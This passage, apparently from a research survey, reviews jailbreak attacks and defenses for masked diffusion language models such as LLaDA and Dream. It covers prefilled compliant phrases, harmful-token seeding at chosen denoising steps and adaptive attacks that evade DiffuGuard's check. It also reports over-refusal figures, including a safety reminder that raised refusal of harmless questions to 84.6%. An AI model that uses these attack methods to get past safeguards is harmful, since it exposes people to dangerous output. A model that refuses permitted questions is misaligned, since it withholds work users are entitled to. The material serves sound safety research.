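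In autoregressive infilling, an immediate end-of-text token already means that nothing belongs between the prefix and suffix, so A2D's refusal would look like a correct answer. A separate refusal token would remove the ambiguity, but it may make the model less safe and less capable. When Jeung and colleagues used a previously unseen symbol instead of the end-of-text token in LLaDA, ASR on gap-filling prompts was 3.1% rather than 1.3%, and the MMLU score was 2.7 points lower.

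## Iterative denoising

In the infilling tests, the model was given fixed harmful text around the gap. But a masked diffusion model also commits its own tokens at each denoising step, and the early ones could determine whether it refuses, much as the first few words do in an autoregressive model.

### Step and position

If the opening of an autoregressive model's reply matters for safety, we can't tell whether that is because the model writes it early or because it comes at the start of the text. Diffusion models let us test these explanations separately, because a diffusion model doesn't have to settle on words in the order they appear.

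In practice, diffusion models still largely fix the tokens near the start of a reply first and those near the end last. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, had LLaDA write 128-token replies in 32 steps and recorded the average position of the tokens it fixed at each step. The average rose almost in a straight line for both harmless and harmful prompts, so LLaDA was writing roughly from left to right. Dream and MMaDA, a diffusion model for text and images, showed the same tendency.

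In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang and colleagues looked for where refusals form. On StrongREJECT, 97% of LLaDA's safe replies followed the same apology pattern. The words "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction during the first 8% of denoising steps, at positions 2–8% of the way into the reply. These refusals come both early in denoising and near the start of the text, so only an experiment can show which of the two matters.

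### Text fixed before the first step

Wang and colleagues put a short phrase, either a refusal or an agreement to help, at one of five positions in an otherwise masked reply of 128 tokens, and the model filled in the rest. The phrase was in place before the first step, so only its position varied. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) on StrongREJECT for fine-tuned and base models.

| Model | Phrase | No phrase | 1% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
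|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, fine-tuned | Compliant | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream, fine-tuned | Compliant | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA, base | Refusing | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream, base | Refusing | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

Inserting a compliant phrase three quarters of the way through the reply raised LLaDA's attack success rate from 1.3% to 29.7%. Text that late in the reply can't affect the opening of an autoregressive model's reply, because the model writes the opening first. In one published example, LLaDA began with an apology but gave harmful instructions after the compliant phrase.

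The phrase's position also made a large difference, as the same phrase was about three times as effective at the start of the reply. Wang and colleagues conclude that tokens committed early affect safety wherever they appear in the reply, and call this "shallow-step alignment". The evidence is strong in LLaDA but weaker in Dream, where the compliant phrase changed the outcome for only about ten of 313 requests when it was placed in the second half of the reply.

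### Changing the step

Wang and colleagues varied the timing in another test, fixing a single refusal word at a chosen step between 1 and 64. They used 100 prompts that mixed plain requests with attacks. In the base models, the word lowered ASR most in the earliest steps and did little after step 8. In the fine-tuned models, its benefit had disappeared by around steps 16 to 32. However, they fixed the word only if the model already ranked it first at some masked position. If this happened less often in later steps, the effect would shrink for that reason alone.

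*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by always forcing the word "Sorry" into the first position of LLaDA's reply and varying only the step at which it was inserted. The paper tested six steps in a 64-step process. Earlier insertion again worked better on disguised harmful prompts. By step 32, about half the words in the reply are already fixed, so inserting an apology can no longer change them.

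Harmful text seems to show the opposite pattern. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2026) seeded LLaDA's partly masked replies with tokens from a harmful answer and let the model finish. On 100 JailbreakBench requests, the attack success rate was 2.0% without seeding, 17.3% with seeding at step 1, and 88.7% with seeding at step 16. But the number of harmful tokens also grew, from one at step 1 to about 16 at step 16. The test therefore shows that a single harmful token can be enough for an attack to succeed, but not whether late tokens matter more than early ones.

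Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, tracked the balance between refusing and complying during generation. At each masked position they computed

g = log( total probability of refusal words / total probability of compliance words )

and added up the results. The sum stayed positive when the model refused a plain harmful request. After seeding with harmful tokens at step 1 it partly recovered, but after seeding at step 8 it did not. Here too, the later seeding involved more tokens.

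The balance already differs between harmful and harmless prompts when every position is still masked. At that point, the ratio inside the logarithm was 5 to 11 times as high for harmful prompts as for harmless ones, and it was higher for a random harmful prompt than for a random harmless one 86–90% of the time. When an attack had already put text into the reply, the latter figure fell to 15–49%, which is no better than chance and often worse. So the model's initial tendency to refuse depends on starting from an empty reply, as it did in safety training.

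### Refusals that appear and then fade

Wang and colleagues examined why a diffusion model that tends to refuse from the start sometimes gives an unsafe reply. For each model, they compiled a list of refusal tokens whose early probability was much higher in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, leaving out those also common in replies to programming tasks. They counted a reply as containing a refusal signal if any listed token became the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions, even if the model later fixed a different token there.

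| Replies | Refusal signal appeared | Model fixed a refusal token | Longest run of steps with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 |

Most unsafe replies thus had a refusal token as the leading candidate at some point during generation. But the criterion behind the 98% figure is easy to meet. One leading token at one position in one step is enough, and LLaDA's list includes ordinary words such as "but", "information" and "provide". The high rates for safe replies in the third column are also unsurprising, since nearly all of those replies are apologies. The last column distinguishes safe from unsafe replies better, because the signal lasted about three to four times as long in safe replies.

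### Committing a refusal early

These results led Wang and colleagues to a decoding rule called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), which fixes a refusal token before the signal fades. It leaves the weights unchanged and works only in the first eight steps and the first eight positions. It fixes the most probable refusal token at a masked position if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

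- The total probability of refusal tokens is higher than it almost ever is for harmless prompts.
- That total exceeds the probability of compliance tokens by a small margin.
- At least one refusal token is among the ten most probable candidates.

RAEC can do this at most twice per reply. The table shows its effect on ASR.

| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
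| StrongREJECT | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | 28.8% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| HarmBench, gap-filling prompts | 40.5% | 34.0% | 26.5% | 12.8% |

The increase for LLaDA on StrongREJECT is a single request. On HarmBench, RAEC prevented about half of Dream's unsafe replies but only about a fifth of LLaDA's. A fifth is a modest gain if 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies really contained a usable refusal. Many of the signals must have been too weak or too brief for the rule, or else one or two fixed words were not enough to make the reply safe.

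Two human readers also found fewer unsafe replies with RAEC, so the improvement does not depend on the automatic judge. On 100 gap-filling prompts from JailbreakBench, they counted 14 and 12 unsafe replies from LLaDA without RAEC, and 7 and 8 with it. Llama-Guard counted 8 without RAEC and 6 with it, so it probably missed some harmful replies. The 100 prompts are too few to show which parts of the rule matter. For example, removing the three-step requirement changed Llama-Guard's count only from 6 to 7.

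Accuracy on school mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a point. Wang and colleagues did not report results on harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. A rule that locks in early refusals would be most likely to do damage on those questions, because it could keep a refusal the model would otherwise have dropped.

### Are the middle tokens more important?

Xie and colleagues argue that the middle of a reply matters more for safety than its opening. They inserted phrases at five positions in LLaDA's replies and found that the attack worked better the later the phrase appeared. When the phrase came at the start, the model often began agreeably but soon went back to refusing. With a phrase in the middle, the model might abandon an initial refusal to stay consistent with the phrase.

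Wang and colleagues found the reverse order, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | The same at every position | Agreement at the start, a reference to a next step in the middle |
| Token positions | 1, 16, 32, 64 and 96 of 128 | 1, 40, 80, 120 and 160 |
| Requests | StrongREJECT | 100 from AdvBench |
| Judge | Llama-Guard, safe or unsafe | GPT-4.1, practical harm on a scale of 1 to 5 |

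The change of phrase alone could explain why Xie and colleagues found inserting a phrase at the start of a reply less effective than inserting one in the middle. Yamabe and Sakuma inserted single words halfway through LLaDA's reply to one harmful request and measured the probability of a refusal. Words that introduce a further step lowered that probability more than most words of agreement. Some unrelated words also lowered it, possibly because they rarely occur in refusals. The test covered only one request, but it suggests that a phrase about the next step is a stronger test than a phrase of agreement. Wang and colleagues' phrase both expressed agreement and introduced a next step, and it was very effective at the start.

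The GPT-4.1 judge may have widened the gap. A reply that starts by agreeing and then refuses has little practical use, so the judge would score it as harmless under Xie and colleagues' instructions.

Neither point explains the rise Xie and colleagues found from the 40th to the 160th token, since they drew from one set of phrases throughout. Reply length might explain it. In Wang and colleagues' test, a phrase at token 96 left at most 32 tokens for the phrase and anything after it, while Xie and colleagues' replies must have been longer than 160 tokens. Nobody seems to have run both tests with the same phrases, reply lengths and judge.

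Both studies found that text fixed deep in a reply can override a refusal at its start. Their results differ only on which position has the most influence, and Wang and colleagues' result is better evidence because they used the same phrase at every position. Neither position test shows whether timing matters, since both studies fixed the phrase before denoising began.

### Training the middle of the reply

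Xie and colleagues based a training method on their finding, called Middle-Token Safety Alignment (MOSA). It rewards the model for making a refusal likely somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens of its reply to a harmful question:

reward = max over k of log p(refusal sentence at k) − max over k of log p(harmful sentence at k)

where k runs over the possible starting positions. Each refusal sentence contains an end-of-text token, so a reply that opens badly should still stop early. A penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions. The training used 3,000 harmful questions and took about 12 minutes on two GPUs.

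For comparison, they trained another copy of LLaDA in the same way but applied the reward to the opening of the response instead of the middle. Averaged over eight jailbreak methods on AdvBench, attacks succeeded 73.3% of the time against the original model, 29.6% after training the opening and 6.8% after training the middle. For Dream, the averages were 64.3%, 25.9% and 5.9%. MOSA was weakest against requests disguised as metaphors, which succeeded 14.3% of the time against LLaDA.

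LLaDA's math score fell from 69.8 to 68.3 and its programming score from 32.8 to 30.4. The paper does not report testing for over-refusal, although in the multiple-choice experiment, training only on harmful examples had made an autoregressive model refuse harmless questions.

MOSA's advantage doesn't prove that middle tokens matter most in an untreated model. Xie and colleagues describe replies in which the model started to comply and then produced the trained refusal. The advantage may therefore come from a second chance to refuse after a bad opening, as with recovery training in autoregressive models. But MOSA always trains from a fully masked reply, so it never trains the model to refuse after harmful tokens are in place.

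### Recovery Alignment

Yamabe and Sakuma put those missing states into the training data. Ordinary safety training lowers the probability of a harmful reply from a fully masked start. They point out that this probability is higher once some harmful tokens are in place, and that lowering the first does not guarantee a fall in the second. Their method, Recovery Alignment, works as follows:

1. Take a request and an answer from BeaverTails, usually a harmful pair.
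2. Mask most of the answer, leaving as many tokens as the model would have fixed by a chosen step.
3. Have the model complete the reply from there several times.
4. Score the completed replies with a reward model and update the weights to favor the better ones.

The chosen step rises steadily during training, so the model starts with easy cases. Training failed when the step was fixed at a high value from the start, and raising it too far led the model to write meaningless replies that still earned a reward. Training only on harmful pairs caused over-refusal, so the data also includes harmless ones. A run takes about 16 hours on four GPUs.

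The table gives LLaDA's attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakBench, judged by GPT-4o, when harmful tokens are seeded at different points in its 128 denoising steps. The fourth row gives results for the same reinforcement learning (RL) without seeded states.

| Training | No seeding | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 16 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.0% | 17.3% | 44.0% | 68.7% | 88.7% | 96.7% |
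| Direct preference optimization | 4.3% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 51.7% | 81.7% | 95.3% |
| MOSA | 0.0% | 6.0% | 24.0% | 46.0% | 79.7% | 94.7% |
| RL from masked replies only | 1.7% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 76.7% | 92.3% |
| Recovery Alignment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 50.7% |

Without seeding, the last three methods look almost equally safe. At step 8, Recovery Alignment is much safer than both MOSA and the matching RL run. The comparison with MOSA is less exact because Yamabe and Sakuma trained their version of MOSA on different data than Xie and colleagues used.

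At step 32, about a quarter of the reply consists of harmful tokens that the model can't remove, and Recovery Alignment still failed on 50.7% of requests. When a safety classifier judged the replies instead, the failure rate was 28.3%, against 92.0% for the untreated model. Yamabe and Sakuma consider it practically impossible to write a safe reply around so many harmful tokens. A2D avoids this problem by training the model to stop instead.

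### Does recovery carry over to other attacks?

The fourth prediction from exposure bias was that training on unfamiliar partial texts would repair refusal for similar texts, but not necessarily for others. The last two rows support the predicted repair well, because only their starting states differed. To test whether it extends to other texts, the next table gives LLaDA's ASR on several attacks that were not used in training.

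| Attack | No added training | RL from masked replies only | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few structural words fixed in the reply | 67.3% | 40.7% | 1.0% |
| Gap-filling prompts | 92.0% | 82.3% | 35.7% |
| Computer-optimized prompts | 58.0% | 25.0% | 11.3% |
| Requests reworded by another model | 44.3% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| Conversations that escalate gradually | 81.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
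| Requests nested in a harmless task | 92.7% | 75.7% | 72.3% |

Recovery Alignment also helped in cases where the prediction didn't require it to. In the last four rows, the model writes the whole reply itself, and Recovery Alignment clearly beat the matching RL run in three of them. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that any harmful reply must eventually contain harmful tokens, which gives the model a later chance to detect them. On nested requests, the difference was within the variation between runs, perhaps because the model didn't recognize the text as harmful and so didn't recover from it.

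Transfer was also weaker in MMaDA, which started with little safety training. Recovery Alignment lowered its attack success rate on gap-filling prompts only from 97.3% to 70.0%. The prediction therefore holds in its cautious form, since the benefit carries over to new attacks but by very different amounts.

LLaDA's average score on eleven ability tests hardly changed, from 52.2% to 52.6%, though its HumanEval programming score fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. Yamabe and Sakuma report no separate test of over-refusal.

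They also found that the reply length an operator chooses can affect safety. With 512 masked positions, the untreated LLaDA gave more harmful replies even without seeding. They suspect this is because a long row of masks suggests a long answer, and refusals are usually short. A safety test at 128 tokens could therefore miss failures at greater lengths.

### Reopening fixed tokens

Recovery Alignment leaves harmful tokens where they are. The fifth prediction suggests that returning them to the masked state (remasking) should make recovery easier. In a study of question answering, the amount of text remasked made a large difference. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, gave diffusion models the correct evidence after the models had already written some reasoning and an answer. The models then answered 41.3% of 150 multiple-choice questions correctly with nothing remasked, 55.6%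 with only the answer remasked, and 96.7% with both the reasoning and the answer remasked.

The old reasoning evidently led the models back to their old answers. When the new evidence was false, remasking everything made the models follow it, and accuracy fell to 8.7%. With short written answers, remasking the reasoning still helped a lot in LLaDA and a related model, but hardly at all in Dream. None of these questions involved harmful requests. If refusal works similarly, remasking only the harmful words could leave text that leads the model to write them again.

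Two defenses let the model revise larger parts of the reply. The method in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* checks the fixed tokens once, after the first block, with a classifier of only about 4,000 parameters. If the classifier flags them as unsafe, the method remasks that block's generated tokens and masks part of the prompt.

*DiffuGuard* instead remasks a random share of the first block and forbids each remasked position from taking its old token again. In Li and colleagues' tests with gap-filling prompts, adding this repair to their other decoding changes cut the ASR from 98.1% to 51.9% in LLaDA and from 80.2% to 7.7% in Dream. The check that triggers the repair compares the model's internal activations on the full prompt with those on the harmful request alone, so an operator would need a way to separate the request from the text around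 it. The model can also still replace the old tokens with other harmful ones, which may be why LLaDA failed on about half of the prompts.

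## Parallel decoding and the choice of tokens to keep

At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts a token for every masked position, and the decoder chooses how many predictions to keep and which ones. Keeping several at once saves time but can combine words that don't belong together. Decoders usually keep the predictions with the highest confidence, which can also mean passing over a refusal word in favor of a compliant one elsewhere in the reply.

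### Why tokens filled together may not match

Suppose the decoder fills m positions at once, given the current partly masked text x. Their joint probability is

q(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x) · … · p(yₘ | x)

Here the decoder treats the new tokens as independent given x, whereas in left-to-right generation each factor also depends on the tokens before it.

Suppose a reply is equally likely to open with "I cannot" or "Here is". The first word is then equally likely to be "I" or "Here", and the second "cannot" or "is". Drawing the two words independently produces each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, so half of the openings are "I is" or "Here cannot". If the two openings were four words long and shared no words, seven draws in eight would mix them.

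*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that allows only "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", where parallel decoding makes "Harry Wars" the most likely answer. The error remains even if each individual prediction is exactly right. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives a lower bound on the error for any model that writes its reply in one step. In the example with two equally likely openings, the bound is one bit, the information needed to tell which opening the words belong to.

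Filling one position at a time avoids the problem, because once "I" is in place the model predicts "cannot". But *PIG* (2026) explains that filling n positions this way takes n passes through the model, while filling them together takes one.

Mixed openings don't necessarily make a model less safe. Suppose it prefers "I cannot" to "Here is" by 95% to 5%:

| Opening | One word at a time | Both words at once |
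|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" | 95% | 90.25% |
| "Here is" | 5% | 0.25% |
| Mixed | 0% | 9.5% |

If half of the mixed openings end in refusal, the refusal rate is still 95%. Parallel decoding makes the model slightly safer if more than half do, and less safe if fewer do. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, LLaDA seldom gave a harmful reply after a single harmful token, so mixed openings may usually end in refusal on plain harmful requests. On disguised requests, which the model is less likely to refuse, fewer than half could easily end that way.

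Taking the most probable token at each position can still mix different responses. If "I cannot" has probability 0.4, "Here is" 0.35 and "This is" 0.25, the most probable first word is "I" and the most probable second word is "is", which together give "I is".

### Trading accuracy for speed

A model that writes a 128-token reply in 64 steps produces an average of two tokens per step. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this average to compare models on 58 benchmarks because it does not depend on the hardware. Using fewer steps makes replies faster, but the model then chooses more tokens without accounting for the others chosen in the same step. *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (2025) notes that producing a fixed number of tokens per step is too cautious at some points and too aggressive at others.

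Many decoders therefore use a confidence threshold. The version in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) permanently fixes every prediction whose probability reaches a set value, between 0.70 and 0.95 in the tests. If none does, it fixes only the most confident one. A high threshold limits the independence error. If two tokens each have probability 0.95, the chance that both are right is at least 0.90, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the example with two equally likely openings, no word would reach the threshold, so the decoder would fix one word and let the model predict the other again.

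Other methods select tokens that hardly depend on each other. *DAPD* (2026) uses the model's attention to estimate which masked positions are linked, and fills positions together only if they have no direct link. *DOS* (2026) also accounts for how masked positions depend on the text already in place. Speculative decoding instead gains speed by checking drafted tokens in parallel, while keeping the target model's distribution.

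### Refusal at different speeds

No published study seems to have measured how often a diffusion model refuses ordinary harmful requests at different numbers of tokens per step. The closest evidence is from *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which tested an attack that places text throughout the reply. The number of steps significantly affected the attack's success, while shorter blocks reduced it only slightly, by no more than about 5% in most models. The average success rate stayed above 85% across block lengths, leaving few refusals to measure.

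*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) suggests that repeated denoising can help a model refuse harmful requests. Computer-optimized prompts succeeded 16% of the time against LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% for Llama-3-8B in earlier work. LLaDA-1.5 sometimes produced words of agreement in early steps but often replaced them with a refusal later. The two models were trained differently, which could explain the gap in success rates. The test forced LLaDA-1.5 to write from left to right, so it doesn't show what happens when the decoder fills many positions at once.

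A proper test would also have to control for reply length, because a longer reply written in the same number of steps has more tokens per step. Jeung and colleagues found that reply length affects safety, either directly or through a side effect like this one. On harmful requests reworded by another model, LLaDA-1.5 had a lower attack success rate (ASR) with shorter replies before further refusal training. After that training, this pattern disappeared, and at 256 tokens the retrained model was less safe than the original.

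### How confidence can exclude a refusal

Low-confidence remasking keeps the most probable predictions and masks the rest again. It compares tokens across the whole reply, so whether it keeps a refusal word at one position depends on the probabilities of unrelated words at other positions. Suppose the top prediction is "sorry" at position 2, with probability 0.55, and "steps" at position 9, with probability 0.60. If the decoder keeps only one token, it keeps "steps". The model then predicts position 2 again with "steps" in place, and "sorry" may no longer come first.

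The probability of a single word can also understate the model's total probability of refusing. If a refusal could open with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", each with probability 0.2, and an answer would open with "Here", with probability 0.4, then "Here" is the most confident prediction even though the probability of a refusal is 0.6. Wang and colleagues' early-commitment rule avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all refusal words.

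Wang and colleagues found that refusal words often ranked first at some position in unsafe replies but rarely stayed there, which fits this explanation. The finding does not show how close those words came to being kept. When they measured how long a refusal signal lasted, they counted it as active once refusal words had a total probability of about 0.6% in LLaDA and 0.2% in Dream, which is so low that almost any selection rule would choose other words.

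In *DiffuGuard*, Li and colleagues looked for the conflict directly in the first eight positions of LLaDA's reply during the first three steps. On disguised harmful requests, one of the model's late layers gave high probabilities to words such as "sorry" and "Here" at different positions at the same time. By the output layer, the probabilities had shifted towards one or the other. The analysis used only the first five examples from the dataset, so it illustrates the conflict but doesn't show how common it is.

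### Choosing tokens at random

If selection by confidence discards refusals, selecting tokens at random should preserve more of them. Li and colleagues tested this, along with a compromise that ranks predictions by

(1 − α) · confidence + α · R

where R is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each position. In the example above, "sorry" has no chance against "steps" when α = 0. At α = 0.3 it wins 39% of the time, and with fully random selection 50%. If the compliant word had a probability of 0.95, "sorry" would win only about 0.2% of the time at α = 0.3. The noise also works in reverse, because a refusal word that leads by the same narrow margin would lose 39% of the time. Randomness can therefore improve safety only if refusal words are more often narrowly behind than narrowly ahead.

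The table gives ASR on disguised requests from WildJailbreak and on gap-filling prompts, and accuracy on school mathematics. Fading noise starts at α = 0.3 and falls steadily to zero by the last step.

| Model | Selection | WildJailbreak | Gap-filling prompts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Confidence | 24.0% | 98.7% | 74.7% |
| | Random | 20.7% | 96.0% | 63.9% |
| | Constant noise, α = 0.3 | 21.0% | 97.1% | 67.6% |
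| | Fading noise | 21.0% | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| Dream | Confidence | 3.3% | 99.2% | 77.5% |
| | Random | 2.3% | 79.2% | 70.6% |
| | Constant noise, α = 0.3 | 2.3% | 80.6% | 74.6% |
| | Fading noise | 2.4% | 80.2% | 76.4% |

The introduction to *DiffuGuard* reports a benefit from randomness of about 10.3% on WildJailbreak, but the table shows a fall of only 3.3 percentage points for LLaDA. Random selection also lowered LLaDA's mathematics score by 10.8 points. In all four models tested, more randomness made the text less fluent, as measured by how well another language model could predict it.

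Fading noise is a better compromise because it acts mainly in the early steps, when a refusal is most likely to take hold. Raising the starting α from its default of 0.3 lowered LLaDA's ASR on WildJailbreak much further, to 14.6% at 0.6 and 13.4% at 0.9, with mathematics scores of 70.7% and 67.3% respectively. A starting α of 0.6 looks better than the default because it prevents many more unsafe replies and lowers the mathematics score by only about one more point. Surprisingly, fading noise did much better than fully random selection, possibly because random choices late in the process undo some of the early benefit.

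Jeung and colleagues' results give less reason to blame selection by confidence. They compared decoding orders on 160 harmful requests, with these ASRs:

| Model | Reworded requests, confidence | Reworded requests, random | Nested requests, confidence | Nested requests, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 76.3% | 73.1% | 56.3% | 58.1% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 57.6% | 51.9% |
| Dream | 11.3% | 11.3% | 40.6% | 11.9% |

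The changes in the two LLaDA models go in both directions and could be due to chance. Only Dream's result on nested requests (harmful requests inside a harmless task) shows a clear benefit, and even that may not come from more refusals. Dream mostly produced end-of-text tokens when it wrote from right to left, and a random order could cause some of the same problem.

### DiffuGuard

DiffuGuard combines fading noise with a check on the first block. It repairs the block if the activations for the full prompt and for the harmful request alone have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less, where 1 means they point in the same direction. To do this, it remasks 90% of the block's generated tokens and fills them in again over eight extra steps.

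The two parts work against different attacks. Noise accounts for the whole improvement on WildJailbreak, while the repair accounts for nearly all of the improvement on LLaDA's gap-filling prompts. The next table shows ASR averaged over six sets of attacks. The "safety reminder" is a system-prompt instruction to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | No defense | DiffuGuard | Safety reminder | Both |
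|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.1% | 31.1% | 30.4% | 17.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 46.7% | 32.0% | 28.2% | 13.4% |
| Dream | 34.9% | 7.6% | 34.0% | 9.4% |
| MMaDA | 62.7% | 40.4% | 39.7% | 18.3% |
| Average | 47.9% | 27.8% | 33.1% | 14.7% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 47.9% to 14.7%, therefore includes the reminder's effect. With DiffuGuard alone, the figure fell only to 27.8%. The reminder can also make a model refuse more harmless questions. When *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* tested a version of it on LLaDA, the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused rose from 11.5% to 84.6%.

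Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defense worked and adjusted their prompts to avoid the check. With both DiffuGuard and the reminder in place, the success rate of one attack rose from 24.4% to 65.6% against LLaDA and from 37.3% to 84.6% against Dream.

The repair relies heavily on parallel decoding. In the tests on LLaDA, the first block was the entire 128-token reply, so the repair might have to fill about 115 positions in eight steps. That is about 14 per step, compared with two per step during ordinary generation in the same tests. Independence errors should be much more common during the repair, although an operator could reduce them by allowing more steps.

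Li and colleagues found that fixing a few words of agreement at the start raised the attack success rate against LLaDA by 76.9 percentage points, which is consistent with the evidence on early denoising steps.

### Adaptive steering and remasking

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking* first measures how long risky tokens stay risky. It scores each token in LLaDA's first block by how closely the model's activations at that token align with a direction associated with harm. A token counts as risky if, when the decoder fixes it, its score is above the normal range for harmless text. In successful attacks, 80% of risky tokens still scored above that range after 32 more steps, and 72% after 96.

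A fixed word cannot change, but in the other cases the model's internal response to it fades as the surrounding text is filled in. In failed attacks, 64% of risky tokens remained above the level after 32 steps and 60% after 96. Risky tokens therefore persist only somewhat more often when an attack succeeds, and many replies are safe even though they contain tokens that remain above the level.

The defense tries to prevent risky tokens as well as remove them. Before use, its developers compute two directions in the model's activations. One separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other separates refusals from compliant answers to the same prompt. At each step, the method then does the following:

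1. It averages the activations at the positions already filled and measures how far they point in the harmful direction.
2. It converts this measurement into a strength between 0 and 1, which stays at 0 below a threshold.
3. It pushes the activations at the masked positions towards refusal by an amount proportional to that strength.

After the first block, a small classifier decides whether to remask the block and 80% of the prompt. Earlier checks work better. On gap-filling prompts, the attack success rate was 59.3% when the classifier checked a quarter of the way through generation and 76% when it checked at the end. Checking after every block lowered the rate to 52.6% but raised the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4%.

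Remasking the prompt lowers ASR more than steering does. The full defense reduced LLaDA's ASR on gap-filling prompts from 85.5% to 63.4%. ASR rose to 73.5% when steering was left out and to 82.0% when prompt remasking was left out. Masking most of a harmful request makes the model unlikely to fulfill it, so some of the improvement may come from replies that don't address the request rather than from refusals.

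The same study compared its method with DiffuGuard and the safety reminder. ASR here is an average over three attacks and two judges.

| Model | Defense | ASR, JailbreakBench | ASR, HarmBench | Mathematics | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | None | 41.4% | 50.4% | 82.5% | 11.5% |
| | Safety reminder | 50.7% | 50.5% | 80.4% | 84.6% |
| | DiffuGuard | 33.5% | 39.4% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
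| | Adaptive steering | 22.7% | 24.9% | 73.0% | 13.8% |
| Dream | None | 18.5% | 21.3% | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| | Safety reminder | 15.8% | 14.7% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| | DiffuGuard | 42.2% | 43.4% | 33.9% | 31.7% |
| | Adaptive steering | 17.3% | 19.3% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

Adaptive steering clearly helped LLaDA but lowered its mathematics score by 9.5 points. It made Dream only slightly safer, though Dream also refused fewer harmless questions.

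These results probably don't show DiffuGuard at its best. Li and colleagues measured a mathematics score of 71.7% for LLaDA with DiffuGuard, against 12.7% in the new study. With Dream, between 68% and 97% of DiffuGuard's replies to the attacks were broken, meaning empty, repetitive or containing stray characters. The two studies used different block lengths, temperatures and numbers of steps, and DiffuGuard's settings may not have suited the new ones. If so, DiffuGuard is fragile, but we can't tell from this comparison which defense is better when each is well tuned.

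### Comparing the defenses

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, take another approach that needs no training. Their method compares the partly written reply with a collection of unsafe texts and adjusts the model's predictions:

safe prediction = ordinary prediction + β · (ordinary prediction − unsafe prediction)

The unsafe prediction is an average of the collected texts, weighted toward those that best match the reply so far. Suppose β is 0.5 and a word has probability 0.30 in the ordinary prediction and 0.80 in the unsafe one. Its new probability is 0.30 + 0.5 · (0.30 − 0.80) = 0.05. A refusal word with probabilities of 0.20 and 0 rises to 0.30. About 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts were enough for the full benefit. The exact value of β in the underlying theorem takes too much computation to find, so in practice the method uses an estimate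 and a strength that the operator has to tune.

The next table shows results on LLaDA before and after each of four other defenses. The figures come from each method's own study, so only the sizes of the changes can be compared, and only roughly.

| Defense | ASR, gap-filling prompts | Mathematics | Speed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | 82.9% → 1.3% | 41.4 → 40.6 (with science) | No extra work per step | Weights, for training |
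| Early commitment of refusals | 40.5% → 34.0% | 54.7 → 54.4 | Uses probabilities already computed | Token probabilities and control of decoding |
| DiffuGuard | 98.7% → 51.9% | 74.7 → 71.7 | Little measured slowdown | Activations, and the request separated from any text around it |
| Adaptive steering | 85.5% → 63.4% | 82.5 → 73.0 | 19.5% more computation | Activations, which it also changes |

A2D, which trains the model to predict end-of-text tokens in harmful replies, is by far the strongest of the four on these prompts. The other three are mainly useful to an operator who can't retrain the model. Early commitment is the easiest to add, but it prevents few failures on LLaDA. Someone who only sends prompts to a closed service can't use any of them.

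A2D may also work better with parallel decoding. A refusal in words needs compatible tokens at several positions, while a single end-of-text token near the start is enough to end the reply. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.5 at each of the first ten positions and the decoder samples all ten at once, the chance that none of them ends the reply is about 0.1%. The same effect could cut off harmless answers, since a probability of 0.05 at each position would end about 40% of replies within ten tokens. Taking the most probable token at each position would avoid those cutoffs and still end the reply wherever the end-of-text token ranks first.

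## From left-to-right generation to diffusion

LLaDA was trained from scratch to generate text by diffusion. Other developers avoid most of the expense of training from scratch by retraining a finished autoregressive model. If the original model refuses harmful requests, retraining might weaken that behavior by changing the weights, or the new decoding procedure might produce a different reply from the same weights.

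### Converting Gemma 4

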